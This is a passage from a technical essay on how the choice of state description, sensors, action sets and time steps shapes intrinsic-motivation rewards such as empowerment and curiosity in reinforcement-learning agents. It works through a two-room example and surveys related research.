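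The cancellation works only if the noise is part of the world and gets renamed along with everything else. Salge and colleagues explain that an agent with perfectly precise actions and sensors would have infinite empowerment, because a single real number can carry unlimited information. A simulation of a deterministic world has no natural noise level, so the programmer has to add one. Suppose the programmer treats readings less than 0.05 apart as identical. An agent that can move to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 then has three distinguishable options, and so does an agent that can move to 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. If the programmer records the cube of each position instead but keeps the 0.05 threshold, the first agent's readings become 0.001, 0.008 and 0.027, which all count as one, while the second agent still has three options. Empowerment then depends on the choice of coordinates again.

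### Merging and splitting

Let G be the group to which a reading S belongs after someone merges the readings into groups. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(A; S) = I(A; G) + I(A; S | G)

The last term is the additional information the exact reading gives about the action once you know the group. It is never negative, so merging can lower mutual information but can't raise it. When the last term is zero, merging leaves mutual information unchanged. For example, if a television shows random pictures that the agent can't influence, putting all the pictures in one group doesn't change the agent's empowerment.

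In the two-room example, when the sensor reports the agent's exact cell, four-step empowerment is 2 bits in the ring room and 4 bits at the entrance of the branching room. Suppose the sensor in the branching room reports only whether the agent is in the left or the right half. The first press determines the half, and the other three don't change the reading. The 16 end cells then produce only two readings, so empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit and the agent chooses the ring room instead. More generally, if the sensor distinguishes *k* groups of end cells, empowerment at the entrance of the branching room is log₂ *k* bits, and the agent chooses that room only if *k* is greater than four.

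| What the sensor reports | Ring room | Branching room | Door with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact cell | 2 bits | 4 bits | Branching room |
| The exact cell in the ring room, only the half in the branching room | 2 bits | 1 bit | Ring room |
| Only the half in both rooms | 1 bit | 1 bit | Tie |
| The exact cell and every button pressed so far | 8 bits | 4 bits | Ring room |

The last row shows the effect of splitting. In the ring room, a record of past presses gives each of the 256 sequences a different reading. It adds nothing in the branching room, where the end cell already identifies the route. Salge and colleagues find that this kind of sensor makes every location in a maze score the same, since every location offers the same number of action sequences. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that sees everything and can do everything has no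 reason to prefer one place to another. They conclude that empowerment needs limits on sensing and acting to be useful, but leave open which limits are right.

Splitting affects entropy and mutual information differently. Suppose someone adds a dial to the ring room and includes its position in the state. The dial jumps at random among eight positions. An even spread over the ring room now has a state entropy of 2 + 3 = 5 bits, more than the branching room's 4 bits. Empowerment in the ring room stays at 2 bits because no button moves the dial.

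Merging states also affects knowledge seekers. When the agent doesn't know how the buttons are wired, the ring room offers about 4.6 bits of information and the branching room four. If the ring room's sensor shows only which pair of neighbouring cells the agent is in, the agent can discover only which two buttons lead to which pair. There are six possibilities, so the ring room now offers log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and the agent chooses the branching room instead.

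A programmer can merge states by accident. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on a line that moves 0.2 at a time, in a program that rounds positions to whole numbers. From 1.5 the agent can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it seems to have one bit of empowerment. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it seems to have none. The line is the same everywhere, so the preference for 1.5 comes entirely from the rounding. The difference would be genuine if the agent's real sensor rounded this way. Finer bins would remove this error, but very fine ones can give every action its own reading, and then every state scores the same, as it does for the all-seeing agent.

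### A box that the agent can or cannot see

Klyubin and colleagues tested the effect of the sensor directly in 2005. Their agent could step in four directions or stay put on an infinite grid, and they calculated its five-step empowerment from each square near a box. They did this for a fixed box, which blocked the agent's way, and for a box that the agent pushed along by walking into it. For each kind of box, they used one sensor that reported only the agent's position and another that also reported the position of the box.

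| | Sensor omits the box | Sensor includes the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable box | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

When the box is fixed, the two maps are identical, because its position never varies and seeing it makes no difference. In terms of the chain rule, the sensor merges no states that the agent could have told apart. In both maps, empowerment dips slightly beside the box, from 61 reachable squares to about 58, because the box blocks a few squares.

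By contrast, the pushable box changes the map only if the agent's sensor includes the box's position. Without that reading, the map is flat, as if there were no box, because the box never stops the agent from moving. With it, empowerment rises near the box to 7.79 bits, or roughly 220 distinguishable outcomes, because two routes to the same square can leave the box in different places and the agent can now see the difference. Salge and colleagues point out that the agent has not gained any power to change the world. It could always have caused all those outcomes, but it needed the better sensor to distinguish them.

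An agent that maximises empowerment would therefore head for the pushable box if its sensor included the box, and would otherwise have no reason to go anywhere. Someone had to include the box in the sensor, although, as Klyubin and colleagues emphasise, nobody had to write it into the formula. When they made a fixed box pushable and kept the sensor the same, empowerment changed with the world's dynamics, without any change to the formula.

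Salge and colleagues later suggested, based on the experiment, that if you want an agent to concentrate on changing its location, a good strategy may be to calculate its empowerment from a location sensor alone. This is almost a method for doing what the relocation claim describes, and a state description chosen for the behaviour it produces can't be canonical.

A state description gives the designer less control than a hand-written reward. An agent with a location sensor is rewarded for having many places to go, but not for being in any particular place. An agent that senses only a lamp is rewarded for staying where it can control the lamp, whether the lamp is on or off. Merging states also can't make a dead end rewarding. An end cell of the branching room scores zero however we group the cells, because the agent can reach only one state from it.

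Researchers who work on empowerment also reply that dependence on the sensor is intentional. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) say a good measure of intrinsic motivation should be "sensitive to and reflective of different agent embodiments" and should work with many kinds of body "without external tuning". A measure that ranked situations identically for a bat and a mole would miss the differences between their bodies. In the paper's experiments, agents with different bodies rebuilt a world of blocks in recognisably different ways.

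This reply works best for animals, because nobody chose their senses to steer an empowerment calculation. Even when a robot's body is fixed, the programmer still decides which readings go into S, and the advice about the location sensor is an example of tuning through that choice. A defender of the reply would have to insist that S include everything the agent senses. That is one of several proposals for a privileged description of states, and it risks the flat scores that a very detailed sensor can produce.

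### Curiosity and learned features

Prediction error, the simplest curiosity reward, changes even when the states are only renamed. Suppose an agent predicts a position of 0.2 and finds 0.3. The squared error is 0.01, the same as when it predicts 1.3 and finds 1.4. If the agent predicts the cube of the position instead, the errors become about 0.00036 and 0.30, so the second reward is over 800 times as large as the first.

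In practice the observations are images, and the designer has to decide what the agent should predict about them. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compared predicting the raw pixels with predicting each of three sets of features, which are lists of numbers that a neural network (a program with many adjustable weights) computes from the image. The first network had random weights that never changed. The second, an autoencoder, learned to compress images so that it could approximately reconstruct them. The third learned inverse dynamics, which means working out from two successive images which action the agent took between them.

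Inverse-dynamics features, from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) by Deepak Pathak and colleagues, are a deliberate way to merge states. A network learns these features while learning to identify the agent's action. Leaves blowing in the background don't help with that task, so the network can ignore them. Two images that differ only in the leaves then get the same features, and the difference doesn't affect the agent's curiosity reward.

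Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone and then measured their scores in video games. Agents that used raw pixels did badly in every environment. Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored an agent that pressed buttons at random in 75% of the 48 Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Inverse-dynamics features led to higher scores than random features in 55% of the games. On Super Mario Bros., agents with either kind of features could transfer what they had learned to a similar level, but only those with inverse-dynamics features could transfer it to a level with a different colour scheme. The reward was prediction error in every case, so these differences come from how the states were described.

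The researchers also say that good features should be stable and compact, which involves "filtering out irrelevant parts of the observation space", and should keep all the important information. Stability is a technical condition, since an agent learns poorly from a reward that keeps changing. But "irrelevant" and "important" have no meaning until someone says what the features are for. The researchers judged the features by points in games, and human designers had decided what earned those points.

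Burda and colleagues also put a television in a maze of nine rooms and gave curious agents an action that changed the channel at random. The agents received a point for reaching the last room, in addition to their curiosity reward. The television drastically slowed learning with both random and inverse-dynamics features, although some agents reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

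Inverse-dynamics features are not a reliable defence against this television. They can leave out whatever the agent doesn't affect, but the agent can change the picture. A new picture is a strong clue that the agent pressed the button, so training encourages the network to encode the pictures. Ideal features would record only that the picture had changed, but trained features may also record what it shows.

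Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured the effect in a simple simulation in which a car moves back and forth in a valley. They divided the possible combinations of position and velocity into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, one extra action froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. For curiosity with inverse-dynamics features, the share of bins visited fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. Random network distillation trains one network to imitate another with fixed random weights, and rewards the agent for observations on which the imitation is still poor. With this method, the share fell from 45.5% to 28.0%. With their own method, which rewards learning progress, it fell only from 76.5% to 67.0%.

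The result was starker in a larger test by Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026, *CIG*), who ran seven exploration methods on the same learning program so that only the reward differed. In three grid-world tasks where the agent's actions could trigger random images, five of the seven dropped to almost no successes, including inverse-dynamics curiosity, random network distillation and a method that tries to spread the agent's visits evenly over states. Before the images appeared, that last method had about twice as many successes as any other on one of these tasks. The harm was much smaller in a puzzle with buttons, where one of the five methods even improved, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. Like Hou and colleagues, they were testing a method of their own, and the rival methods differ in more than their features, so the size of the drops can't be attributed to the features alone.

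In the two methods that worked in the grid worlds, the agent trains several predictors on the same experience and earns more reward where they disagree. When pictures are random, all the predictors eventually predict the same average picture, so the reward fades. Expected information gain vanishes in the same way.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, propose another remedy:

reward = current prediction error − error that will remain after training

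A second network estimates the error that will remain after learning, and the reward is the prediction error minus this estimate. With random pictures, the two soon become equal and the reward disappears. Setting the estimate to zero everywhere gives the simplest curiosity reward, whether it predicts pixels or learned features. The subtraction therefore corrects that reward's assumption that the world is fully predictable, which is false regardless of the agent's intended task.

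Under both remedies, the reward still depends on how states are described. Joseph and colleagues measure disagreement as the distance between predictions in a learned model's internal features, so stretching one of those features would change which experiences earn the most reward. Bhaskara and Wang let the designer choose whether to measure error in pixels, learned features or something else. They also note that, for a network of limited size, the remaining error includes patterns that a better network could have learned.

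An agent's reward determines whether watching random images counts as failure. If the reward is meant to measure learning, the agent has failed, because by definition there is nothing to learn from noise. An agent rewarded for spreading its observations evenly has not failed, since every random image is a new observation. Hou and colleagues still count its behaviour as poor exploration, because their 100 bins record the car's position and velocity but not the random numbers. Their test, like the rewards it compares, depends on a decision about which differences between states matter.

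## Is there one correct way to divide the world into states?

A state description would stop being a hidden parameter if some argument singled out one way of dividing the world without appealing to the behaviour a designer wants. Physics, computer science and statistics all offer possible methods for choosing a division. For each method, we need to know what someone must supply before using it, whether it then produces only one division, and whether a reward computed from that division still ranks some states above others. If every state earns the same reward, the description is useless for motivation, however objective it is.

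### The full physical state

The most obvious candidate for a single correct division is the microstate, a complete specification of the position and motion of every particle. Defining microstates requires a physical theory, but nobody chooses a physical theory in order to control a robot's behavior. Given the theory, there is only one complete description, apart from differences in naming.

In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore estimate that the microstate of one cubic centimetre of argon takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits to specify, and that only half of this information helps to predict the microstate a nanosecond later. If temperature, pressure and the number of atoms are fixed, the gas's internal energy takes 33.3 bits to specify, and 28.9 of them help to predict what comes after the next millisecond. Physicists have well-tested theories at both levels and at several in between. Shalizi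 and Moore point out that this would be puzzling if the world forced a single level of description on us.

Empowerment is also a poor guide at this level. Pressing a button leaves a physical trace, such as a little warmth, so almost every sequence of actions ends in a different microstate. The two rooms then score 8 and 4 bits, as they did when the sensor recorded every press, and these scores would be the same even if every button in the ring room led to the same cell.

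### States that behave alike

At the other extreme, we could merge all states that behave in the same way. The formal version of this idea is bisimulation, which Milner and Park introduced around 1980 in the theory of concurrent programs, according to *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. To find the groups, a program starts with all the states in one group, splits any group whose members differ in their rewards or in their chances of reaching some other group, and repeats until no group splits. The result is the unique coarsest grouping that satisfies the definition.

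The standard definition of equivalent states is a problem here because it already contains a reward. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) gives an example with four states and one action. If all four states have a reward of zero, they merge into one. If one has even a slightly positive reward, it splits off, and the others separate according to their chances of reaching it.

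In the two-room example, we can at least treat cells with different numbers of buttons as different states. The four ring cells still merge, because they all have four buttons that lead to ring cells. In the branching room, cells at the same depth merge. Within each room, every sequence of four presses then ends in the same group, so both rooms score zero bits.

Empowerment itself doesn't work as the missing reward in these rooms. With exact cells as the states, four-step empowerment is 2 bits everywhere in the ring room, and 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 bits at successive depths of the branching room. Using these values as rewards produces the same groups as before. But when we recompute empowerment with those groups as the states, it is zero everywhere, so it no longer provides the rewards we used to form them.

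Exact bisimulation is also fragile, since a tiny difference in a measured probability separates two states. Allowing a tolerance fixes this, but the grouping may no longer be unique. If three states have rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and the tolerance is 0.1, the middle state can join either neighbour. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) acknowledges that many such groupings may exist and picks one arbitrarily. Ferns and colleagues instead measure the distance between states as a weighted sum of the difference in rewards and the difference in what happens next. They suggest the discount factor γ as a natural weight for the second part, so the description of states would depend on a choice about time.

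We could require bisimilar states to give the same sensor readings instead of the same rewards. The grouping would then depend on the sensor.

### States that predict alike

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, quote Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary encyclopedia, which sorts animals into groups such as stray dogs, embalmed ones and those that have just broken a flower vase. They object that this scheme is uninformative about animals. Their own rule puts two histories in the same causal state if every possible future has the same probability after both.

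Causal states predict the future as well as the complete history does. A grouping that combines two histories with different futures predicts less well, because it has to average two forecasts. Any other grouping that predicts equally well can therefore only split the causal states further, which requires more memory without improving the prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states are the only grouping that combines the best possible prediction with the least memory. Like the uniqueness proof for path occupancy, this proof makes no assumptions about anyone's wishes, but it starts from a process with a fixed set of symbols that someone has to choose.

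A simple lamp shows how much that choice matters. Every second, the lamp shows red with probability one half. Otherwise it shows amber or green, alternating between the two regardless of how many reds come in between. A typical sequence is red, amber, red, red, green, amber, red, green.

An observer who sees all three colours needs to remember only the last colour other than red, because that determines whether amber or green comes next. The process has two causal states, and they are equally common, so the observer needs one bit of memory.

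If we merge amber and green, the observer sees only "red" or "not red", and the sequence becomes a series of fair coin tosses. Every history gives the same forecast, so there is only one causal state.

If we merge red and amber instead, the observer sees only "green" or "not green". Suppose *k* seconds have passed since the last green. The lamp may have shown red every time, or amber once and red the other *k* − 1 times. It can't have shown amber twice without a green in between. That makes *k* + 1 possible sequences, all equally likely. In *k* of them amber has already appeared, and the next colour is green with probability one half. In the remaining one, green cannot come next. Therefore

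probability that green comes next = k / (2k + 2)

The values 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on are all different. Each value of *k* is therefore a separate causal state, so there are infinitely many causal states.

| What the observer sees | Causal states | Average memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| Red, amber or green | 2 | 1 bit |
| Red or not red | 1 | 0 bits |
| Green or not green | Infinitely many | About 2.71 bits |

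The lamp is the same in all three rows. The method gives a unique answer for each row, but no way to choose between the rows. Choosing the most predictable description would not help, because, as Shalizi and Moore remark, a single group containing every state is perfectly predictable. They conclude that the first choice of observables reflects what we can measure and what interests us, and that the physics determines everything after that.

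Causal states can still correct a bad description. In some liquid crystals, the rod-shaped molecules look the same from either end. A sensor that reported which end pointed up would record pure chance, so the causal states would leave out this distinction. They would also merge all the pictures on a television showing random noise into one state.

We can apply causal states to an agent by grouping histories that give the same forecast for every sequence of button presses. In the ring room, each button leads to a fixed cell, so the agent's present cell has no effect on later ones. The whole room is therefore a single causal state and scores zero bits, while the branching room still scores four. If we rewire the ring so that the buttons move the agent zero, one, two or three cells clockwise, the agent can still reach the same cells in the same number of presses. Only the assignment of buttons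 to moves in each cell has changed. But the present cell now affects where each button leads, so the ring room has four causal states and scores two bits. This changes which door the agent chooses if it looks only one press ahead, because the branching room then scores one bit, which is between the ring room's old and new scores. The causal states therefore depend on which presses count as the same action in different cells.

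### What an agent needs to know about its situation

Empowerment researchers group states into contexts. Salge and colleagues define a context as whatever an agent knows about the present state of the world, such as that it is somewhere north of a landmark. The minimal optimal context is the least information, measured by entropy, that gives the agent the same average empowerment as knowing the exact state. Klyubin and colleagues hoped that a robot could use such contexts to build an understanding of the world from its own abilities.

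Salge and colleagues add that this context is "not necessarily unique". For example, suppose there are three equally common kinds of room. Each has a lamp and four switches, and the agent may use one switch.

| Kind of room | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 | Switch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Off | On | On | Off |
| B | Off | On | Off | On |
| C | On | Off | Off | On |

An agent that knows the kind of room has one bit of empowerment. It keeps that bit if it can't tell A from B, because switches 1 and 2 work the same way in both. The same is true of B and C, where it can use switches 3 and 4. But it would lose empowerment if it couldn't tell A from C, because every switch has opposite effects in those two rooms. Room B can therefore be grouped with either A or C, and both groupings require the same amount of information.

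The context can also hide differences in empowerment. Suppose a switch controls a lamp in one room. In another, equally common room, the switch does nothing and the sensor always reads "no lamp". The agent has one bit of empowerment in the first room and zero in the second. If it doesn't know which room it is in, it has half a bit, exactly the average of the two. The minimal optimal context therefore merges the rooms, and an agent that scores states by context has no reason to prefer the working switch.

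The method also takes the sensor, the actions and the number of steps as given. An agent can use it to find which facts about its present situation it can ignore, but only after someone has decided which results count as different.

### Variables that any two agents can translate

People often arrive at the same categories without agreeing on a goal. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out most of the things a word might refer to. They also cite evidence that different neural networks develop similar internal representations. If many kinds of minds divide the world in the same way, that division has some claim to be correct.

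Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that guarantee such agreement. In their setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but each uses a different hidden variable to explain how the parts are connected. Alice's variable is a natural latent if you can work it out from either X₁ or X₂ alone and if, once you know it, learning X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂ any better. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. You can measure it in any small region, and once you know it, learning the detailed state of one region barely helps you predict the state of a distant one.

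If Alice's variable is a natural latent, she can calculate it from Bob's, provided that Bob's variable fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. Bob's variable then contains all the information the two parts share, including Alice's variable, which she can read from either part. Alice can be sure of a translation only if she can read her variable from each part alone, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable. When both agents use natural latents, each can calculate the other's variable from their own.

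The theorems also hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, tossed in two batches of 1,000. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about whether the first had more heads or tails is only 0.058 bits. From this they show that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch.

This is a strong argument for the rival view because it relies on translation and not on anyone's goals, but a natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that you can calculate with certainty from either part of the observations and that accounts for everything connecting the two parts. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂, and the theorems assume that division.

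The two rooms show why the division matters. Suppose the agent has chosen its door and its buttons at random. Let X₁ be the sensor reading just after the agent enters and X₂ the reading much later. In the ring room the later cell depends only on the last button, and in the branching room the first reading is always the entrance. The natural latent is therefore which room the agent is in, and both rooms score zero bits because the agent can't leave either of them. Now let X₁ be the reading after the fourth press. In the branching room, both readings then show the same end cell, so the natural latent also includes the end cell. The branching room now scores four bits and the ring room still scores zero, which gives the agent a reason to enter the branching room.

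### The scale with the strongest causes

Erik Hoel proposed describing a system at the scale where its causal relationships are strongest. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) argues that a coarse description can be more informative about causes and effects than a complete one. Hoel measures causal strength by effective information. If you set the system to each of its states equally often, effective information is the mutual information between the state you set and the one that follows.

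Consider a machine with eight states. From any of the first seven, it jumps at random to one of those seven, and from the eighth it stays where it is. The effective information is

3 − (7/8) log₂ 7 ≈ 0.54 bits

If we merge the first seven states, the machine has two states and always stays in the one it is in. Its effective information is then one bit, more than with the original states.

The coarse description yields more information because each description's states are set equally often. This means you set the machine to state eight an eighth of the time in the full description, but half of the time in the coarse one. If you also set it to state eight half of the time in the full description, that description yields one bit as well. The maximum over all ways of setting the states is the channel capacity, and merging states can never raise it. *When the map is better than the territory*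 links causal emergence to channel capacity, which defines empowerment. An agent that calculates empowerment already uses the best distribution, so it gains nothing from the coarse description.

Critics have concentrated on this assumption. A survey, *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), describes the philosopher Dewhurst's view that Hoel's theory concerns our explanations and not new causal powers. The survey adds that no evidence favours equal frequencies over others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the advantage disappears if you use the states' actual frequencies. Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) accepts the calculation for average effective information, but reports that the other measures of causation it tested do favour coarse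 descriptions. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) concedes that the first version of the theory needed equal frequencies. It still recommends them, but presents a new version that works without them.

The new version may answer that objection, but it can also be unclear what intervening on a coarse variable means. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) discusses the average of two quantities that have different effects. Suppose only the first of two dials controls a motor. Turning either dial by two units raises their average by one, but only the first dial changes the motor's speed, so "the effect of raising the average" has no definite meaning. *Causal Emergence* (2022) raises this problem against Hoel's account. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), a rise in effective information counts as emergence only after someone has specified an acceptable map from the detailed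 states to the coarse ones.

If someone presses buttons at random in the two rooms, merging the four ring cells raises the effective information of the whole system from 4.27 to 4.31 bits. Causal states merged the same cells under the ring room's original wiring, and so did both divisions for natural latents. The three methods agree because they all count a difference only if it affects or predicts something else, and the present ring cell has no effect on later ones. Their agreement need not mean that the division is correct, since a person in the ring room might still care which cell they are in, for example because one is warmer.

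### A reference measure for continuous states

When states are continuous, even renaming them can reverse a ranking by entropy, as it did when a programmer recorded the cube of a position. The physicist E. T. Jaynes avoided this by comparing the density p(x) with a reference density m(x):

H = −∫ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / m(x)] dx

Like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this entropy uses only a ratio of densities, so it no longer depends on the coordinates, but it does depend on m.

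| Reference density m(x) | Entropy when the agent wanders evenly over 0 to 1 | Entropy over 1 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (even in position) | 0 bits | −1 bit |
| 3x² (even in the cube) | −1.30 bits | 1.21 bits |
| 1/x (even in the logarithm) | 1.44 bits | −1.31 bits |

Jaynes looked for m in the symmetries of a problem. If shifting every position by the same amount leaves the problem unchanged, m should be constant. If multiplying every position by the same factor leaves it unchanged, m should be proportional to 1/x. We have to know which of these symmetries the problem has, and many problems have neither.

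The statistician Harold Jeffreys had a more automatic rule, which makes m proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how quickly the probabilities of the possible readings change as x changes. For a given sensor, the rule gives only one answer, which is equivalent in all coordinates, so one has to choose a sensor instead of coordinates. In the example of the cube-shaped tank, if a ruler measures the side with the same error everywhere, m is constant and the agent prefers the first stretch. If a gauge measures the volume with the same error everywhere, m is proportional to 3x² and the agent prefers the second.

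In mechanics, volume in the space of all positions and momenta is one measure that doesn't depend on any instrument. By Liouville's theorem, the motion of a closed system leaves this volume unchanged. The measure has a good claim to be canonical, but it applies to the full microstate. The same theorem implies that the entropy of a probability distribution over microstates never changes while the system stays closed. If the agent is part of the system, none of its actions can produce more of this entropy than any other.

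### Does the agent's body settle the question?

Several of these methods give a unique answer once we know what the agent observes. Researchers who work on empowerment determine this from the agent's body, which works well for animals because biologists can discover what they sense.

Even when a robot's body is fixed, a programmer has to decide whether a record stored inside it counts as a sensor reading. Salge and colleagues' model treats an agent's memory as separate from its sensor. If a robot remembers its button presses and that record is counted as a reading, the robot chooses the ring room instead of the branching room.

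A designer who also chooses the body might use the formula to choose its sensors. Salge and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that evolution tends to raise an organism's empowerment, and suggest that adapting a body in this way should produce sensible sensors. But an additional sensor reading can never lower empowerment, so the formula alone sets no limit on adding sensors, which leads back towards an agent that sees everything. Salge and colleagues argue that the limit comes from the resources an organism uses to process information. Evolution should remove sensors that aren't useful enough to justify those resources, such as the eyes of fish that live in permanent darkness.

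This burden is real for an animal, but for a robot someone has to decide how many bits of empowerment a sensor must add to be worth having. Suppose the threshold is two bits and the robot already has a detector that shows which half of a room it is in. Replacing that detector with one that shows the exact cell adds three bits at the entrance of the branching room and one bit in the ring room, so the upgrade is worthwhile only in the branching room. With a threshold of four bits, it isn't worthwhile in either room.

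A programmer working with an existing robot can take its sensors as given, much as the biologist does. But a designer may still have to choose the sensors, and in the two rooms a different sensor is enough to send the robot through the other door. The argument from the body gives each robot a suitable state description, but it doesn't determine which robot to build. If the designer picks a sensor to get the robot through a particular door, they are choosing the robot's goal. Picking the cheapest sensor avoids that, but then the robot's preference between the rooms could reverse when the price of a detector changes.

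## What do the action set and the time step contribute?

After deciding what a robot can sense, a designer must still decide which of its movements count as separate actions and how long each action lasts. These choices make no real difference to behavior under some rewards, but under others, just adding a few actions that duplicate existing ones can change what the agent does.

### Buttons with the same effect

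An agent that presses buttons at random produces 2 bits of action entropy per press in the ring room, which has four buttons, and 1 bit in the branching room, which has two. Suppose the branching room instead had eight identical buttons for each move. An agent choosing evenly among the 16 buttons at each fork would produce log₂ 16 = 4 bits per press, although only two cells could come next.

| | Ring room | Branching room, 2 buttons | Branching room, 16 buttons |
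|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy per press | 2 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits |
| Four-step empowerment | 2 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Highest long-run state entropy | 2 bits | About 4 bits | About 4 bits |

The maximum occupancy principle rewards action entropy, so the new buttons can change the agent's choice. At a discount factor of 0.8, the ring room is worth 10 bits in total. The branching room is worth about 3 bits with the old buttons and 11.8 with the new ones, so the agent switches to the branching room. At a discount factor of 0.99, it stays with the ring room, because the branching room offers only four presses. But if the electrician also fits eight dead buttons in every end cell, an agent stuck there earns 3 bits per press forever, and the branching room is worth about 304 bits, compared with 200 for the ring room.

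The formula for the best achievable value shows what the copies add. With β = 0, this value is the logarithm of a sum with one term per action. If every action has *m* copies, then

ln Σ (*m* × term) = ln *m* + ln Σ (term)

Each decision is therefore worth ln *m* more. If the agent never dies and every state has the same number of copies, all values rise equally and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if only some states have copies.

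Empowerment ignores copies. Let A be the move and L the particular button the agent uses for it. By the chain rule,

I(A, L; S) = I(A; S) + I(L; S | A)

The last term is zero because, once you know the move, also knowing the button doesn't help you predict the result. So no way of choosing among the 16 buttons can carry more information than the best way of choosing between the two moves.

This protection depends on the maximisation in empowerment's definition. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent chooses all actions equally often, the mutual information between action and result is only about 0.08 bits. Empowerment is one bit, because the best distribution uses the last action half of the time. A program that assumes equal choice to save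 computation loses this protection.

A copy of an action makes no difference to a knowledge seeker that knows it is a copy. If the ring room gets a fifth button and the agent doesn't know which of the four cells the button leads to, the agent has 2 more bits to learn.

Copies of an action can also appear without anyone adding them. In the 5 by 5 grid that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used, an agent that walks into the outer wall stays where it is. In a corner, two of the four moves have the same effect as staying put, but the formula counts all five actions. If every next state were equally valuable, the agent would stay in the corner with probability 3/5. Merging the three equivalent actions would lower that probability to 1/3, and would lower the most the agent could earn there per step from 2.32 bits to 1.58. Both food sources are in corners, so merging would make the food less attractive.

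### Several moves as one action

Bundling, which treats a series of moves as a single action, also changes the action set. At the entrance of the branching room, one press can reach either of two cells, so one-step empowerment is 1 bit. If two presses count as one action, the agent has four actions that lead to four different cells, and one-step empowerment rises to 2 bits. The ring room scores 2 bits either way, so it scores higher than the branching room when each press is an action but ties with it when each pair of presses is.

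Jung and colleagues point out that one can always treat sequences of *n* actions as single actions "at a higher level of decision making". This works because empowerment depends only on the list of options and their results, which is also why the formula doesn't determine how much movement belongs in one action. If the new action set contains every possible pair of presses, bundling has the same effect as looking twice as many steps ahead.

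It is different if each action repeats the same press. The agent then looks just as far ahead but has fewer chances to switch to a different press. Suppose it always looks four presses ahead and must repeat each chosen press a fixed number of times.

| Presses per choice | Ring room | Branching room | Door with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 4 bits | Branching room |
| 2 | 2 bits | 2 bits | Tie |
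| 4 | 2 bits | 1 bit | Ring room |

In the ring room, the agent can still reach any cell by pressing one button four times. In the branching room, it can reach only the two end cells on the "always left" and "always right" paths. The look-ahead is the same in all three rows, so only the length of an action changes the agent's choice.

### A pendulum, a bicycle and a gymnast

Jung and colleagues held actions in this way when they applied empowerment to three simulated machines. The pendulum was a pole that started hanging down and had to swing back and forth to reach the top, because its motor was too weak to lift it in one go. The bicycle moved at constant speed and fell if it leaned more than 12 degrees. The acrobot was a two-part robot that hung from a bar like a gymnast and had a motor only at the hips.

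At each step, the program worked out where each action would lead, calculated the empowerment of each resulting state and chose the action that led to the highest value. The movements were deterministic, so the researchers had to add noise.

| Machine | Actions | Choices looked ahead | Each choice held for | Sequences | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Torques of −5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 and 5 | 3 | One simulation step | 125 | 0.01 |
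| Bicycle | Lean left or right, turn the handlebar left or right, do nothing | 3 | Four simulation steps | 125 | 0.001 |
| Acrobot | Torques of −1 and 1, and "balance" | 5 | Four simulation steps | 243 | 0.01 |

No formula included the goal of swinging up or balancing. The pendulum still swung up and stayed upright, almost exactly as it did under a controller optimised for that task. The bicycle stayed up from a wide range of starting positions, and the acrobot swung into a handstand and held it.

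The researchers held actions to limit computation. Otherwise, the bicycle's look-ahead would have covered 12 separate choices, or about 244 million sequences, and the acrobot's 20 choices, or about 3.5 billion. But they "informally determined" the look-ahead itself, using the shortest one "necessary to achieve the desired effect" in each experiment. They also write that the look-ahead, the step length and the noise affect one another, that each machine needs its own values, and that they knew no disciplined way to find them except trial and error. These values can't be canonical, because the researchers chose them for the behaviour the values produced.

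The acrobot's third action may also have raised the score of the handstand, the position it was designed to hold. Full torque in either direction can't hold a handstand, so Jung and colleagues added a "balance" action, which they calculated from the robot's physics near that position. Far from the handstand, the calculated torque exceeds the motor's limit, and the action becomes the same as one of the other two. Five choices between two distinct actions have at most 32 results, which limits empowerment to 5 bits. Near the handstand all three actions differ, so the limit is log₂ 243, or about 7.9 bits.

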